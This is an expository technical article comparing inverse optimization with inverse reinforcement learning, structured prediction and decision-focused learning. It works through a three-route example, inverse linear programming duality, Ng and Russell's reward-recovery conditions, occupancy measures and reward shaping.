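# Inverse optimization compared with inverse reinforcement learning, structured prediction and decision-focused learning

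## What it means to recover an objective from decisions

Inverse optimization infers an objective from decisions. Solving an ordinary optimization problem means finding the best decision in a set of allowed ones, given an objective such as keeping a cost low. Inverse optimization starts with the decision and finds an objective that would make it the best one in the set. For example, a transport planner who sees only the routes that drivers take can try to work out how much they dislike delays and tolls.

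The name "inverse optimization" comes from operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning, routing and scheduling. Machine learning researchers arrived at related tasks in other ways and named them inverse reinforcement learning, structured prediction and predict-then-optimize.

The usual argument for recovering an objective, instead of just copying the decisions, is that an objective remains useful under changed circumstances better than a habit does. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) credits this argument to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a road closes, a memorized route may be worthless, but the driver probably still dislikes tolls.

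### Forward and inverse problems

The forward problem is the optimization problem that, by assumption, the decision maker solves. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, a survey of the operations research literature, write it as

minimize f(x, θ) over all x in X,

where x is a decision, X is the feasible set (the decisions that are possible or permitted) and θ stands for whatever the observer does not know. In the simplest case f is linear. Each decision is then a list of attributes, θ is a list of weights of the same length, and the cost θ·x is the sum of each attribute times its weight. This list of weights is the objective vector.

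The inverse problem takes X and an observed decision x̂ as given and looks for weights such that

θ·x̂ ≤ θ·x for every x in X.

Any θ that meets this condition is a rationalizing objective. (Many papers call it "consistent" with the data, a word that statisticians reserve for estimators that approach the truth as data accumulate.) Each rival decision adds an inequality that rules out half of the space of possible weights, on one side of a plane through the origin. The remaining weights form a cone, as *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) points out. With many observed decisions, the cone can shrink to the origin alone, because people are erratic or because the assumed form of the objective is wrong. The observer then stops requiring exact optimality and picks the θ that minimizes a loss, which measures how badly θ fits.

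### Four settings and their data

In the simplest setting, the decision maker has a single optimization problem, which they may solve repeatedly under different conditions. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues give the example of an experienced driver who receives a set of customer demands and chooses a route to serve them. The observer sees the demands and the routes, but not the cost the driver assigns to going from one customer to the next. The observer also may not learn how well a decision turned out. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) describes a system that recommends treatments and then receives as feedback only what a senior doctor would have prescribed, since patients may never report whether the treatment worked.

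Inverse reinforcement learning concerns decisions that follow one another. Its forward problem is usually a Markov decision process, which consists of

- a set of states s and a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

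A policy π assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each action. Its value from a starting state s0 is the expected discounted total

V(s0) = E[R(s0, a0) + γR(s1, a1) + γ²R(s2, a2) + …],

and an optimal policy has the highest attainable value from every state. Reinforcement learning searches for such a policy using experience that includes the rewards. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), posed the reverse problem of extracting the reward from observed, optimal behaviour. The observer sees either the whole policy or, more often, a finite set of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. In the classical version the observer also knows the transition probabilities.

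Despite the added complexity, the structure is close to that of the driver's problem. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes lost and money spent. The value of a policy is then a sum of its expected discounted feature totals, with the same weights. These totals correspond to a route's delay and toll, and the unknown weights multiply them in the same way.

In structured prediction, the decision is an output with internal parts, such as the grammatical parse of a sentence or a path across a map, and the aim is to learn a mapping from inputs to outputs. The data are inputs paired with correct outputs. Many methods assign each possible output a score that depends on the input, and return the output with the highest score. Mathematically, this is again a forward problem with unknown weights, but the score need not describe how the correct outputs were produced. A score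 that yields the right parses is sufficient, even if the linguist who annotated the sentences was not maximizing it.

Predicting costs from context requires different data from inverse optimization. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, consider a planner who must choose a route before knowing the travel times, using clues such as the weather and the hour. The planner trains a model on past records of these clues and the travel times that followed, uses it to predict the cost vector, and then solves the forward problem with the prediction. The records must include past costs but need not include anyone's decisions. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025), in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, distinguish this setting from inverse optimization because predict-then-optimize methods need past objectives as training data, which someone who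 observes only decisions does not have.

### A traveller and three routes

A traveller chooses among routes A, B and C to minimize θ1·delay + θ2·toll. The observer knows each route's delay and toll, and sees the traveller take B.

| Route | Delay | Toll | Cost | Cost if θ = (1,1) | Cost if θ = (1,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4θ1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2θ1 + θ2 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4θ2 | 4 | 12 |

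B costs no more than A when 2θ1 + θ2 ≤ 4θ1, which simplifies to θ2 ≤ 2θ1. It costs no more than C when 2θ1 + θ2 ≤ 4θ2, which simplifies to 2θ1 ≤ 3θ2. Leaving aside the case where both weights are zero, the two inequalities together force both weights to be positive, and B is optimal exactly when

2/3 ≤ θ2/θ1 ≤ 2.

This single choice shows only that, for this traveller, a unit of toll is as bad as somewhere between two thirds of a unit and two units of delay. B ties with C at the lower end of the range and with A at the upper end.

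Multiplying both weights by ten multiplies every cost by ten and leaves the ranking of the routes unchanged, so the observer can learn the direction of θ but not its length. The weights θ = (0,0) also satisfy both inequalities. They give every route a cost of zero, so B is optimal, but so is every other route. An objective that fits the observation without separating it from the alternatives is degenerate. Ruling it out requires a further condition, such as a fixed length for θ.

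A whole range of ratios remains possible because of the shape of the feasible set. The three routes are like corners of a polygon, and a corner can stay optimal for many directions of the weight vector. Most routing, scheduling and assignment problems have feasible sets with corners. Oki and Sakaue (2026) observe in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* that on a curved feasible set, such as an ellipsoid, a single optimal decision determines the direction of θ.

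### Suboptimality loss and decision regret

Now let the observer propose a candidate θ. Write x(θ) for the decision that is best under the candidate, θ* for the true objective, and x* for the decision that is best under the truth. One measure of the candidate's error is the suboptimality loss, which Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, introduced:

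suboptimality loss = θ·x̂ − θ·x(θ).

It is the amount by which the observed decision falls short of the best available one, measured by the candidate objective, and it is zero exactly when the candidate rationalizes the observation. The other measure is decision regret:

decision regret = θ*·x(θ) − θ*·x*.

This is how much worse the candidate's decision is than the best one under the true objective. If the decision maker chose optimally, x* and x̂ have the same value under that objective, and the two formulas differ only in that the true and candidate roles are swapped. The suboptimality loss evaluates the true decision under the candidate objective, while decision regret evaluates the candidate's decision under the true objective.

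For example, under the candidate (1,3), route A costs 4 and the observed route B costs 5, so A is the optimal route and the suboptimality loss is 1. Under the truth (1,1), A costs 4 and B costs 3, so the decision regret is also 1.

The two measures agree here only because of the candidate's scale. The candidate (0.1, 0.3) describes the same preferences and still selects A, so its decision regret is still 1, but its suboptimality loss drops to 0.1. At θ = (0,0) the suboptimality loss is zero, while decision regret depends on how the traveller breaks the three-way tie. Elmachtoub and Grigas assume the worst outcome, which gives a regret of 1. They note that if ties could be broken in the candidate's favour, a model that always predicted zero would have no regret.

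When the observed decision is optimal under θ*, the two measures sum to (θ − θ*)·(x̂ − x(θ)), which in the example is (0,2)·(−2,1) = 2. Sakaue and colleagues study this sum for an observer who revises the candidate after each new decision. Kitaoka (2026) explains in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* that the sum is the safer target. Since neither measure can be negative, a bound on the sum bounds both, whereas a bound on one measure gives no bound on the other.

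An observer can compute the suboptimality loss from decisions alone, but computing decision regret requires the true objective, which the observer lacks. In the cost-prediction setting, the true costs of past days are on record, so the planner can compute any model's regret on those days. Much of the difference between the fields' methods follows from this. Elmachtoub and Grigas call decision regret the SPO loss, Sakaue and colleagues call it the estimate loss, and Besbes and colleagues call it regret.

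### Three aims

An observer may want the objective's weights, a model that reproduces the decisions, or decisions that are good by the true objective. A method can achieve one of these aims and fail at another, though the aims are easy to confuse.

Recovering θ is the most ambitious aim, and taken literally it is impossible. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues define an "identifiability loss", the squared gap between the true and the candidate objective values, but set it aside. It can't be evaluated from decisions alone, and any strictly increasing transformation of an objective leads to the same decisions. Decisions may not fully reveal even the direction of θ. If all three routes used the same amount of fuel, no choice among them could show how much the traveller cares about fuel. Oki and Sakaue take this as a reason to score an estimate by the decisions it leads to. But some questions require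 the weights. A planner who wants to know how much delay a toll is worth to drivers needs the ratio θ2/θ1, and a range from 2/3 to 2 may be too wide to be useful.

When the goal is to reproduce decisions, the natural measure of error is the distance between the predicted and observed decisions. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues call the square of this distance the predictability loss. The candidate (1,3) predicts A, at (4,0), but the traveller took B, at (2,1), so its predictability loss is 4 + 1 = 5. The candidate (1, 1.9) predicts B and has no loss, although its ratio is nearly twice the true one. This error shows only when the choices change, for example if the traveller has to choose between a route with delay 3 and no toll and another with no delay and toll 2. Under the true weights (1,1), the second route has the lower weighted total, 2 against 3. Under (1, 1.9), the first route has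 the lower total, 3 against 3.8, so the prediction is wrong.

Agreement with observed behaviour can also be a poor guide to quality. Arora and Doshi warn that two policies may differ in only one state, but the task may depend on that state. They prefer to compare the two policies' values under the true reward, which is the equivalent of decision regret for Markov decision processes. Conversely, a mismatch may be harmless. If the traveller's true weights were (1,2), A and B would both cost 4, so a service that always recommended A to a traveller who always took B would never match the traveller's choice, but its recommendation would be equally good.

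The difference between reproducing decisions and choosing well grows when decision makers misjudge the costs. *Conformal Inverse Optimization* (Lin, Delage and Chan, 2024) considers a ride-hailing platform that learns from the paths its drivers take. Drivers act on a perceived cost of each road, which differs from the true travel time. The paper therefore measures a recommended path's actual optimality gap under the true costs and its perceived optimality gap under the driver's own. Suppose the traveller acts on weights (1,1) while the true weights are (1,3). A model that reproduces the choice of B then has a perceived gap of 0 and an actual gap of 1, because A is the better route under the true weights.

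Perceptions that differ between people create another problem. Suppose some travellers take A and others take B. The candidate (1,2) assigns 4 to both routes, so its suboptimality loss is zero for every traveller, but it gives no reason to recommend one route over the other. If the true objective is (1,1), each recommendation of A wastes one unit. Lin and colleagues construct a similar two-variable problem in which the good and bad decisions tie under the fitted objective. By stretching the feasible set, they can make both the actual and the perceived gap arbitrarily large, however much data the observer collects.

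## 1964 to 2005: which objectives make one observed decision optimal

In the earliest work on recovering objectives, researchers assumed that a single observed decision was exactly optimal and worked out which objectives could make it so. They did not account for erratic behavior or mistaken perceptions.

### Control laws and quadratic costs

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) looked for every objective, or "performance index" in control engineering, that makes a given control law optimal. A control law is a rule that sets an input, such as the force of a motor, from the measured state of a system. Kalman restricted the problem to linear systems with constant coefficients, a single input, a fully measured state, a linear control law and a quadratic cost.

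In the smallest case the state is one number x, the deviation from a target. It grows by itself, and the input u pushes it back:

dx/dt = x + u, with u = −kx.

Any gain k above 1 stabilizes the system by driving the deviation to zero. The cost is the integral over time of qx² + u², where q is the unknown weight on deviation relative to effort. The standard solution of the forward problem gives q = k² − 2k for the optimal gain. A gain of 3 is therefore optimal for q = 3. A gain of 1.5 would need q = −0.75, which rewards deviation. A gain between 1 and 2 stabilizes the system but isn't optimal for any cost of this form with q ≥ 0.

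Kalman's general condition uses the return difference. To find it, an engineer cuts the feedback loop, sends in a signal of unit size at some frequency, and subtracts the signal that comes back from the one sent in. Kalman proved that the optimal laws are exactly those stable laws whose return difference never falls below one in absolute value, whatever the frequency. In the example, the square of that absolute value at frequency ω is (ω² + (k − 1)²)/(ω² + 1), which is at least one only when k is at least 2, as the direct calculation found. Engineers had long valued feedback because it reduces the effect of variations in components, and Kalman pointed out that his theorem connected this benefit to optimality.

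The theorem is informative because some stable laws fail the test, but whether any fail depends on which costs the analyst admits. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear feedback law of this kind is optimal for some quadratic cost once the cost may include products of state and input. In the example, the cost (u + kx)² expands to u² + 2kxu + k²x². It is zero when u = −kx and positive otherwise, so it makes any chosen gain k optimal, but only by restating the control law. An observer therefore learns nothing about a controller from the fact that it is optimal for some cost in this larger class. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, later gave necessary and sufficient conditions for two criteria to yield the same optimal feedback law.

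### Shortest paths and a prior cost

*On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem* (Burton and Toint, 1992) applies the question to networks and adds a prior guess at the objective. Its main example is a traffic planner who has an estimated cost for every road. Drivers assess roads differently, but the planner knows some of the routes they take and wants to change the estimates as little as possible while making those routes the shortest. A second application is in seismology, where earthquake waves take the fastest path through the ground and the unknown costs are travel times through small cells of rock.

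If c̄ᵢ is the prior cost of road i and cᵢ the revised cost, the problem is to

minimize ½ Σ (cᵢ − c̄ᵢ)²

subject to cᵢ ≥ 0 and to one inequality for every rival path between the same endpoints: the rival must cost at least as much as the observed path. These are the inequalities θ·x̂ ≤ θ·x, with road costs as the unknown weights.

The number of rival paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so Burton and Toint avoided listing them. Their algorithm starts from the prior costs and computes the shortest paths. Where an observed route and the shortest path separate and later rejoin, it compares the costs of the two stretches. It imposes the most violated inequality, adjusts the costs, and repeats until none is violated. On a city network with 1,447 roads and 6,806 prescribed paths, it finished after 468 iterations, with only 229 constraints active at the solution. Burton and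 Toint generated the prescribed paths themselves, so these tests measure computing effort, not whether the revised costs resemble the costs drivers perceive.

While Burton and Toint's paper was under review, Stephen Vavasis sent them a more compact formulation. It adds a variable for the shortest distance between each pair of nodes, which replaces an exponential number of inequalities with a polynomial number. Burton and Toint recognized its theoretical importance but expected the extra variables to slow down practical computation. Their sequel, *On the use of an inverse shortest paths algorithm* (1994), handles road costs that cannot vary independently, for example when a single weight on tolls affects every toll road.

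### Why the inverse of a linear programme is a linear programme

Extra variables of this kind are available for every linear programme, that is, every problem with a linear cost and linear constraints. Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in a paper also titled *Inverse Optimization*, used them to treat the whole class at once. Write the forward problem as

minimize θ·x subject to aᵢ·x ≥ bᵢ for every constraint i.

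The derivation begins with a way to prove that a decision is optimal without comparing it with every rival. Give each constraint a multiplier πᵢ ≥ 0, chosen so that the multipliers combine the constraint vectors into the cost vector: θ = Σ πᵢaᵢ. Then every feasible x satisfies

θ·x = Σ πᵢ(aᵢ·x) ≥ Σ πᵢbᵢ.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on x, so it is a lower bound on the cost of any decision. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that make this bound as high as possible.

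The observed decision x̂ is optimal if its cost equals such a bound. The difference between the two is Σ πᵢ(aᵢ·x̂ − bᵢ). No term in this sum can be negative, so the difference is zero only if every term is zero. This means πᵢ = 0 for every constraint that x̂ satisfies with strict inequality, a condition known as complementary slackness. Conversely, if x̂ is optimal, the duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that multipliers with these properties exist.

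So far θ has been fixed. Now let it be unknown. Because the observer knows x̂, they also know which constraints are binding, meaning that x̂ meets them with equality. The rationalizing objectives are therefore exactly the vectors

θ = Σ πᵢaᵢ, summed over the binding constraints, with πᵢ ≥ 0.

These conditions are linear in θ and π together because x̂ is data. If x were also unknown, the complementary slackness conditions would contain products of unknowns.

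To choose one vector from this cone, Ahuja and Orlin minimize the distance to a nominal cost c, which serves the same purpose as Burton and Toint's prior. In the L1 distance, Σ |θⱼ − cⱼ|, only the absolute values are nonlinear. They can be removed by writing each change as an increase minus a decrease, θⱼ − cⱼ = αⱼ − βⱼ with both parts nonnegative, and minimizing Σ (αⱼ + βⱼ). At the minimum, no weight has both an increase and a decrease, since reducing both by the same amount would lower the total. The objective and all the constraints are now linear, so the inverse problem is itself a linear programme. The same is true for the L∞ distance, the largest absolute change, once one more variable is added as an upper bound on all the absolute changes.

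Ahuja and Orlin extended the unweighted L1 result, which they credit to Zhang and Liu (1996), to changes with different weights. *A further study on inverse linear programming problems* (1999) had also given simple methods for the yes-or-no decisions common in networks.

### The three routes as an inverse linear programme

The traveller's routes have delay and toll A = (4,0), B = (2,1) and C = (0,4). Let the traveller also mix routes over many trips, so that the feasible set is the triangle with these corners. With x₁ for average delay and x₂ for average toll, its sides are

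- x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 4, the side through A and B;
- 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 8, the side through B and C;
- x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, the side through A and C.

At B, the first two constraints are binding and the third has room to spare. Every rationalizing objective therefore has the form

θ = π₁(1,2) + π₂(3,2), with π₁, π₂ ≥ 0.

The first vector alone gives a ratio θ₂/θ₁ of 2, and the second alone gives 2/3. These are the limits found earlier by comparing B with each rival.

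Suppose that the nominal cost is (1,3), under which A costs 4 and B costs 5. The inverse problem is to minimize α₁ + β₁ + α₂ + β₂ subject to

π₁ + 3π₂ = 1 + α₁ − β₁,
2π₁ + 2π₂ = 3 + α₂ − β₂,

with all variables nonnegative. The solution is π₁ = 1.5 and α₁ = 0.5, with everything else zero. The nearest rationalizing objective is θ = (1.5, 3), at distance 0.5. Lowering the toll weight to 2 would also make B optimal, but that is a change of 1. Raising the delay weight is more efficient because A has two more units of delay than B and only one unit less of toll.

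Other distances lead to other answers:

| Distance to (1,3) | Nearest θ | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| L1, sum of the changes | (1.5, 3) | 0.5 |
| L2, least squares | (1.4, 2.8) | about 0.45 |
| L∞, largest single change | (1.33, 2.67) | about 0.33 |

All three have the ratio 2, the edge of the permitted range, where A and B tie. The smallest possible change produces a tie because the adjustment stops as soon as the observed decision is no worse than its rivals. Ahuja and Orlin find the same for shortest paths, where the observed path becomes "an alternate shortest" path alongside the old one. Solving the forward problem again with the recovered costs may therefore return A instead of B.

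The ratio also depends heavily on the nominal cost. If the nominal cost is (1, 0.5), the nearest solution in L1 distance is (1, 2/3), at the other end of the range. If it is (1, 1), the cost stays the same because it already makes B optimal.

### How hard the inverse problem is

For many network problems, the inverse is no harder than the original. To solve the inverse shortest path problem in L1 distance, Ahuja and Orlin compute the shortest path once under the nominal costs, then lower the cost of each road that is on the observed path but not on the shortest one. Each reduction equals the extra cost of reaching the end of that road by using it rather than the shortest route there. The reductions add up to the difference in cost between the two paths, so the smallest total change equals the suboptimality loss of the observed path under the nominal costs. These two quantities differ in the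 three-route example, where the loss is 1 but the change is 0.5, because changing the delay weight by one unit changes the cost difference between A and B by two.

Ahuja and Orlin also proved more generally that if the forward problem can be solved in polynomial time for every linear objective, so can its inverse under the L1 and L∞ distances. The proof uses only the inequalities θ·x̂ ≤ θ·x. To test a candidate θ, solve the forward problem with it. If the optimal decision has a lower objective value than x̂, it gives a violated inequality; otherwise, all the inequalities hold. The ellipsoid method can use these tests to find the nearest θ without a list of the constraints. Ahuja and Orlin considered this method impractical for large problems. According to Chan and colleagues, a simpler loop became a common approach to problems with whole-number decisions. It solves the forward problem, adds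 the violated inequality and solves the inverse problem again.

All of this requires observing the decision. Ahmed and Guan (2002), in *The Inverse Optimal Value Problem*, showed that matching a given optimal cost without knowing which decision achieved it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The difficulty appears in the three-route example, where the cheapest route costs 4 under both θ = (1,3) and θ = (3,1), but 6 halfway between them, at (2,2). Vectors that fit a known cost can therefore have vectors between them that don't fit, whereas those that fit a known decision always form a convex cone.

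### Conic problems

Many forward problems have curved constraints or costs, such as an investor's trade-off between return and variance, and cannot be written as linear programmes. In *Inverse Conic Programming with Applications* (2005), Iyengar and Kang extended the duality argument to conic problems, which require some function of the decision to lie in a convex cone. When the cone is the set of vectors with nonnegative entries, this requirement is an ordinary list of inequalities.

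In the form that Chan and colleagues give, the forward problem minimizes f(x, θ) subject to constraints gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 or their conic equivalent. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which generalize the multiplier conditions above, are

∇f(x̂, θ) + Σ λⱼ∇gⱼ(x̂) = 0 and λⱼgⱼ(x̂) = 0 for every j,

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to x and the multipliers λ lie in the cone. If some point satisfies the constraints strictly, these conditions identify the rationalizing objectives. Once x̂ is known, the constraint gradients are just numbers. If ∇f is also linear in θ, apart perhaps from a constant, the conditions are linear equations in θ and λ, and the inverse problem is convex. A quadratic cost qualifies, because its gradient at a known point is linear in the unknown coefficients. Unknown parameters inside the constraints bring back products of unknowns, and the general problem becomes hard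 again.

A decision can also narrow down the objective more when the feasible set is curved than when it has corners. Suppose the traveller could choose any combination of delay and toll in a disc of radius √5 around (3,3), and still chose (2,1). Only one constraint is binding there, so the conditions require θ to be a multiple of (1,2). The ratio must therefore be exactly 2, whereas on the triangle the same decision allowed any ratio from 2/3 to 2.

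### What the nominal cost contributes

In all of these formulations, the zero cost vector satisfies the optimality conditions, but minimizing the distance to the nominal cost keeps it from being chosen. In the three-route example, (0,0) is 4 units from the nominal cost (1,3) in L1 distance, while (1.5,3) is 0.5 units away. The nominal cost also determines the scale of the cost vector, which the choice of B leaves open.

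This protection can fail even when a prior exists. If the nominal cost is (−1,−1), meaning that the traveller prefers longer delays and higher tolls, the nearest rationalizing objective is (0,0). A small error in the data can also produce this result. If the observer records B's toll as 1.5 instead of 1, the point (2, 1.5) lies inside the triangle, where no constraint is binding. The sum of constraint vectors then has no terms, so θ = (0,0) is the only solution for any nominal cost, unless the observer stops requiring exact optimality.

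Whether a nominal cost is available depends on the application. Ahuja and Orlin describe a planner who knows the existing travel costs and sets tolls to make drivers adopt the best overall traffic pattern. Here x̂ is the target pattern, the nominal cost is known, and the distance is the total toll or the largest toll. Chan and colleagues distinguish such design problems from estimation problems, where x̂ is observed behaviour and the nominal cost is a belief. A road planner can base that belief on road lengths and speed limits, and a seismologist can base it on the geology.

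Human preferences usually come with no nominal cost to start from. Setting the nominal cost to zero doesn't help, because the nearest rationalizing objective is then always zero. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 excludes zero but still allows any ratio between them. Ng and Russell had the same problem in 2000, when they wrote down the linear conditions for a policy to be optimal in a Markov decision process and had no prior reward to stay close to.

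## 2000 onward: inverse reinforcement learning as an inverse linear programme

Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning informally in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and two years later Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gave the first algorithms for it. Nobody can inspect a person's or an animal's rewards directly, and engineers often know which factors matter in a task but not how to weigh them. Ng and Russell name two uses for a recovered reward: teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations (apprenticeship learning), and finding out what a natural system is optimizing.

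### Ng and Russell's condition

In the simplest case, the observer knows the transition probabilities and the expert's whole policy, there are finitely many states, and the reward R(s) depends only on the state. Let T_E be the matrix whose row for state s lists the chances of each next state when the expert acts in s. The expert's values satisfy V = R + γT_E V, so

V = (I − γT_E)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The values are therefore linear in the unknown reward.

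A policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in a single state improves it. The expert receives R(s) in state s whatever they do there, so only the value of the next state matters. If T_a is the transition matrix for always taking action a, the expert's policy is optimal when T_E V ≥ T_a V for every a. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(T_E − T_a)(I − γT_E)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

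This is one linear inequality for each state and each alternative action.

Since R = 0 satisfies all of them, Ng and Russell looked for a reward that separates the expert's actions from the rest. Write Q(s,a) for the value of taking a once in state s and following the expert afterwards. Their programme maximizes

Σ over states of [Q(s, expert's action) − highest Q(s, any other action)] − λ Σ |R(s)|

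subject to the condition above and a bound |R(s)| ≤ R_max. The last sum is an L1 penalty, which favours rewards that are zero in most states, and λ sets its strength. The gap in each state is the smallest of several linear functions of R. An extra variable that lies below all of these functions can replace it, which makes the whole problem a linear programme.

The bound R_max is necessary because doubling R doubles both the gaps and the penalty. Without it, the programme would either return zero or grow without limit. A process with two states and a discount factor of 0.5 shows the effect. In state 1, action a stays there and action b moves to state 2, which has one action and no exit. The expert picks b. The values are V(2) = 2R(2) and V(1) = R(1) + R(2), so the condition V(2) ≥ V(1) reduces to R(2) ≥ R(1). With R_max = 1, the programme maximizes

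0.5(R(2) − R(1)) − λ(|R(1)| + |R(2)|).

The solution is R(1) = −1 and R(2) = 1 for any λ below 0.5, and zero in both states for any λ above 0.5. Whether the recovered reward shows a strong preference or none therefore depends on λ, which the observer chooses and which has nothing to do with the expert.

Ng and Russell demonstrated their algorithms on small discrete and continuous problems, including a 5 × 5 grid and the "mountain car", a standard test in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. On the grid, the expert walks from the lower left corner to the upper right, and each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. Shaz-5 replicated the grid experiment publicly in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* and obtained a reward that closely approximated the true one. The true reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, and an L1 penalty favours such rewards,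 so success on the grid is weak evidence about how well the algorithms recover rewards spread over many states.

### From values to visit frequencies

Ng and Russell's argument uses dynamic programming, which compares actions one state at a time. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) contrasts this argument with a derivation by duality, in the tradition of Ahuja and Orlin. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues write the duality derivation in a form that makes its link to inverse linear programming easy to see.

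From here on, the reward r(s,a) may depend on the action as well as the state, and r stands for the list of all its entries. Let μ(s) be the probability of starting in state s. The optimal values solve the linear programme

minimize (1 − γ) Σ μ(s)v(s)

subject to v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a)v(s′) for every state s and action a.

Any v that satisfies these constraints is at least as high as the optimal value in every state, and the optimal values also satisfy them, so minimizing gives the optimal values. The factor 1 − γ only sets the scale.

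To form the dual, give each constraint a multiplier d(s,a) ≥ 0 and add the constraints up. The sum is a lower bound on the objective if every v(s′) has the same coefficient in both, which requires

Σ over a of d(s′,a) = (1 − γ)μ(s′) + γ Σ over s and a of T(s′|s,a)d(s,a)

for every state s′. The bound is then r·d, the sum of r(s,a)d(s,a), and the dual problem is to maximize r·d subject to these equations and d ≥ 0.

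The multipliers have a concrete meaning. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted frequency with which it visits each pair of state and action:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ × (probability of being in s and taking a at time t).

With the factor 1 − γ, the frequencies add up to 1. The equations set the frequency of each state s′ equal to the share of starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, call them the Bellman flow constraints and give a short proof that their solutions are exactly the occupancy measures of stationary policies, whose choice of action depends only on the current state. Given a solution d, take the policy that chooses a in state s with probability d(s,a) divided by the total for s. For a fixed policy, the equations have only one solution, because discounting makes the matrix of the system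 invertible. Both d and the policy's occupancy measure solve the equations for this policy, so they are equal.

Choosing a policy is therefore the same as choosing a point in a polytope, and the objective to maximize is linear. An observer who sees the expert's occupancy measure d_E is like the planner who sees one corner of a feasible set.

### The feasible reward set

A reward r rationalizes the expert when

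r·d_E ≥ r·d for every occupancy measure d.

The vectors r that satisfy these inequalities form the normal cone of the polytope at d_E, the set of directions in which no point of the polytope lies further out than d_E. Kim and colleagues restrict this cone to rewards that are nonnegative and add up to 1, which gives the feasible reward set.

By duality, r belongs to the cone if and only if some v satisfies

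v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a)v(s′) − r(s,a) ≥ 0 for every s and a (primal feasibility),

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s)v(s) − r·d_E = 0 (zero duality gap).

Call the left-hand side of the first line w(s,a). It measures how much v(s) exceeds the return from taking a once and collecting v afterwards. Using the flow constraints to replace (1 − γ)μ in the second line turns it into

Σ d_E(s,a)w(s,a) = 0.

This is complementary slackness again: w must be zero wherever the expert goes. It gives an explicit formula for every rationalizing reward:

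r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a)v(s′) − w(s,a),

with any v at all, and any w ≥ 0 that is zero on the pairs the expert visits.

Each step has a counterpart in Ahuja and Orlin's argument:

| Inverse linear programming | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| decision x | occupancy measure d |
| cost vector θ, to minimize | −r, since r is to be maximized |
| constraints on x | flow constraints and d ≥ 0 |
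| observed decision x̂ | expert's occupancy measure d_E |
| multipliers of the constraints | −v for the flow constraints, w for d ≥ 0 |
| θ = Σ πᵢaᵢ | r = v(s) − γ Σ T v(s′) − w |
| πᵢ = 0 where x̂ leaves slack | w(s,a) = 0 where d_E(s,a) > 0 |

Each flow constraint is an equation, equivalent to two opposite inequalities, so its multiplier may have either sign. The only other change is the feasible set.

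Ng and Russell's inequalities follow from the formula when the expert visits every state and always takes the same action in each. Setting w to zero on those actions determines v, and requiring w ≥ 0 on the other actions gives the inequalities. If the expert never reaches some state, Ng and Russell still require the policy to be optimal there, while the occupancy version does not. The occupancy version also covers experts whose choices depend on what happened earlier, as *Efficient Performance Bounds* notes, because it uses only how often they visit each state-action pair.

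In the two-state process, suppose the expert starts in state 1. The flow constraints are

0.5d(1,a) + d(1,b) = 0.5 and d(2) = d(1,b).

The polytope is a line segment. At one end is always staying, with d(1,a) = 1 and the other entries zero. At the other end is the expert, with d(1,b) = d(2) = 0.5. Comparing r·d at the two ends gives

r(1,b) + r(2) ≥ 2r(1,a).

The dual conditions give the inequality just found. The expert visits (1,b) and 2, so v(2) = 2r(2) and v(1) = r(1,b) + r(2). The inequality follows from substituting this value of v(1) into the remaining constraint, v(1) ≥ r(1,a) + 0.5v(1).

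### Shaping and other rewards that fit

The zero reward satisfies the inequality, with 0 on both sides, and so does any constant reward c, with 2c on both sides. Under these rewards every policy is equally good, so the expert's policy is optimal.

A less obvious family comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learning system towards its goal. Ng, Harada and Russell asked in 1999 which additions leave the optimal policies unchanged. Their answer starts from an arbitrary number Φ(s) for every state, called its potential, and adds

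γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory the potentials cancel, apart from −Φ(s0) at the start. Every policy's value from s0 changes by that same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other addition is safe in every decision process.

In the two-state process, let Φ(1) = p and Φ(2) = q. Shaping adds −0.5p to r(1,a), 0.5q − p to r(1,b) and −0.5q to r(2). The left side of the inequality changes by (0.5q − p) − 0.5q = −p, and the right side by 2 × (−0.5p) = −p, so the condition holds after shaping if and only if it held before.

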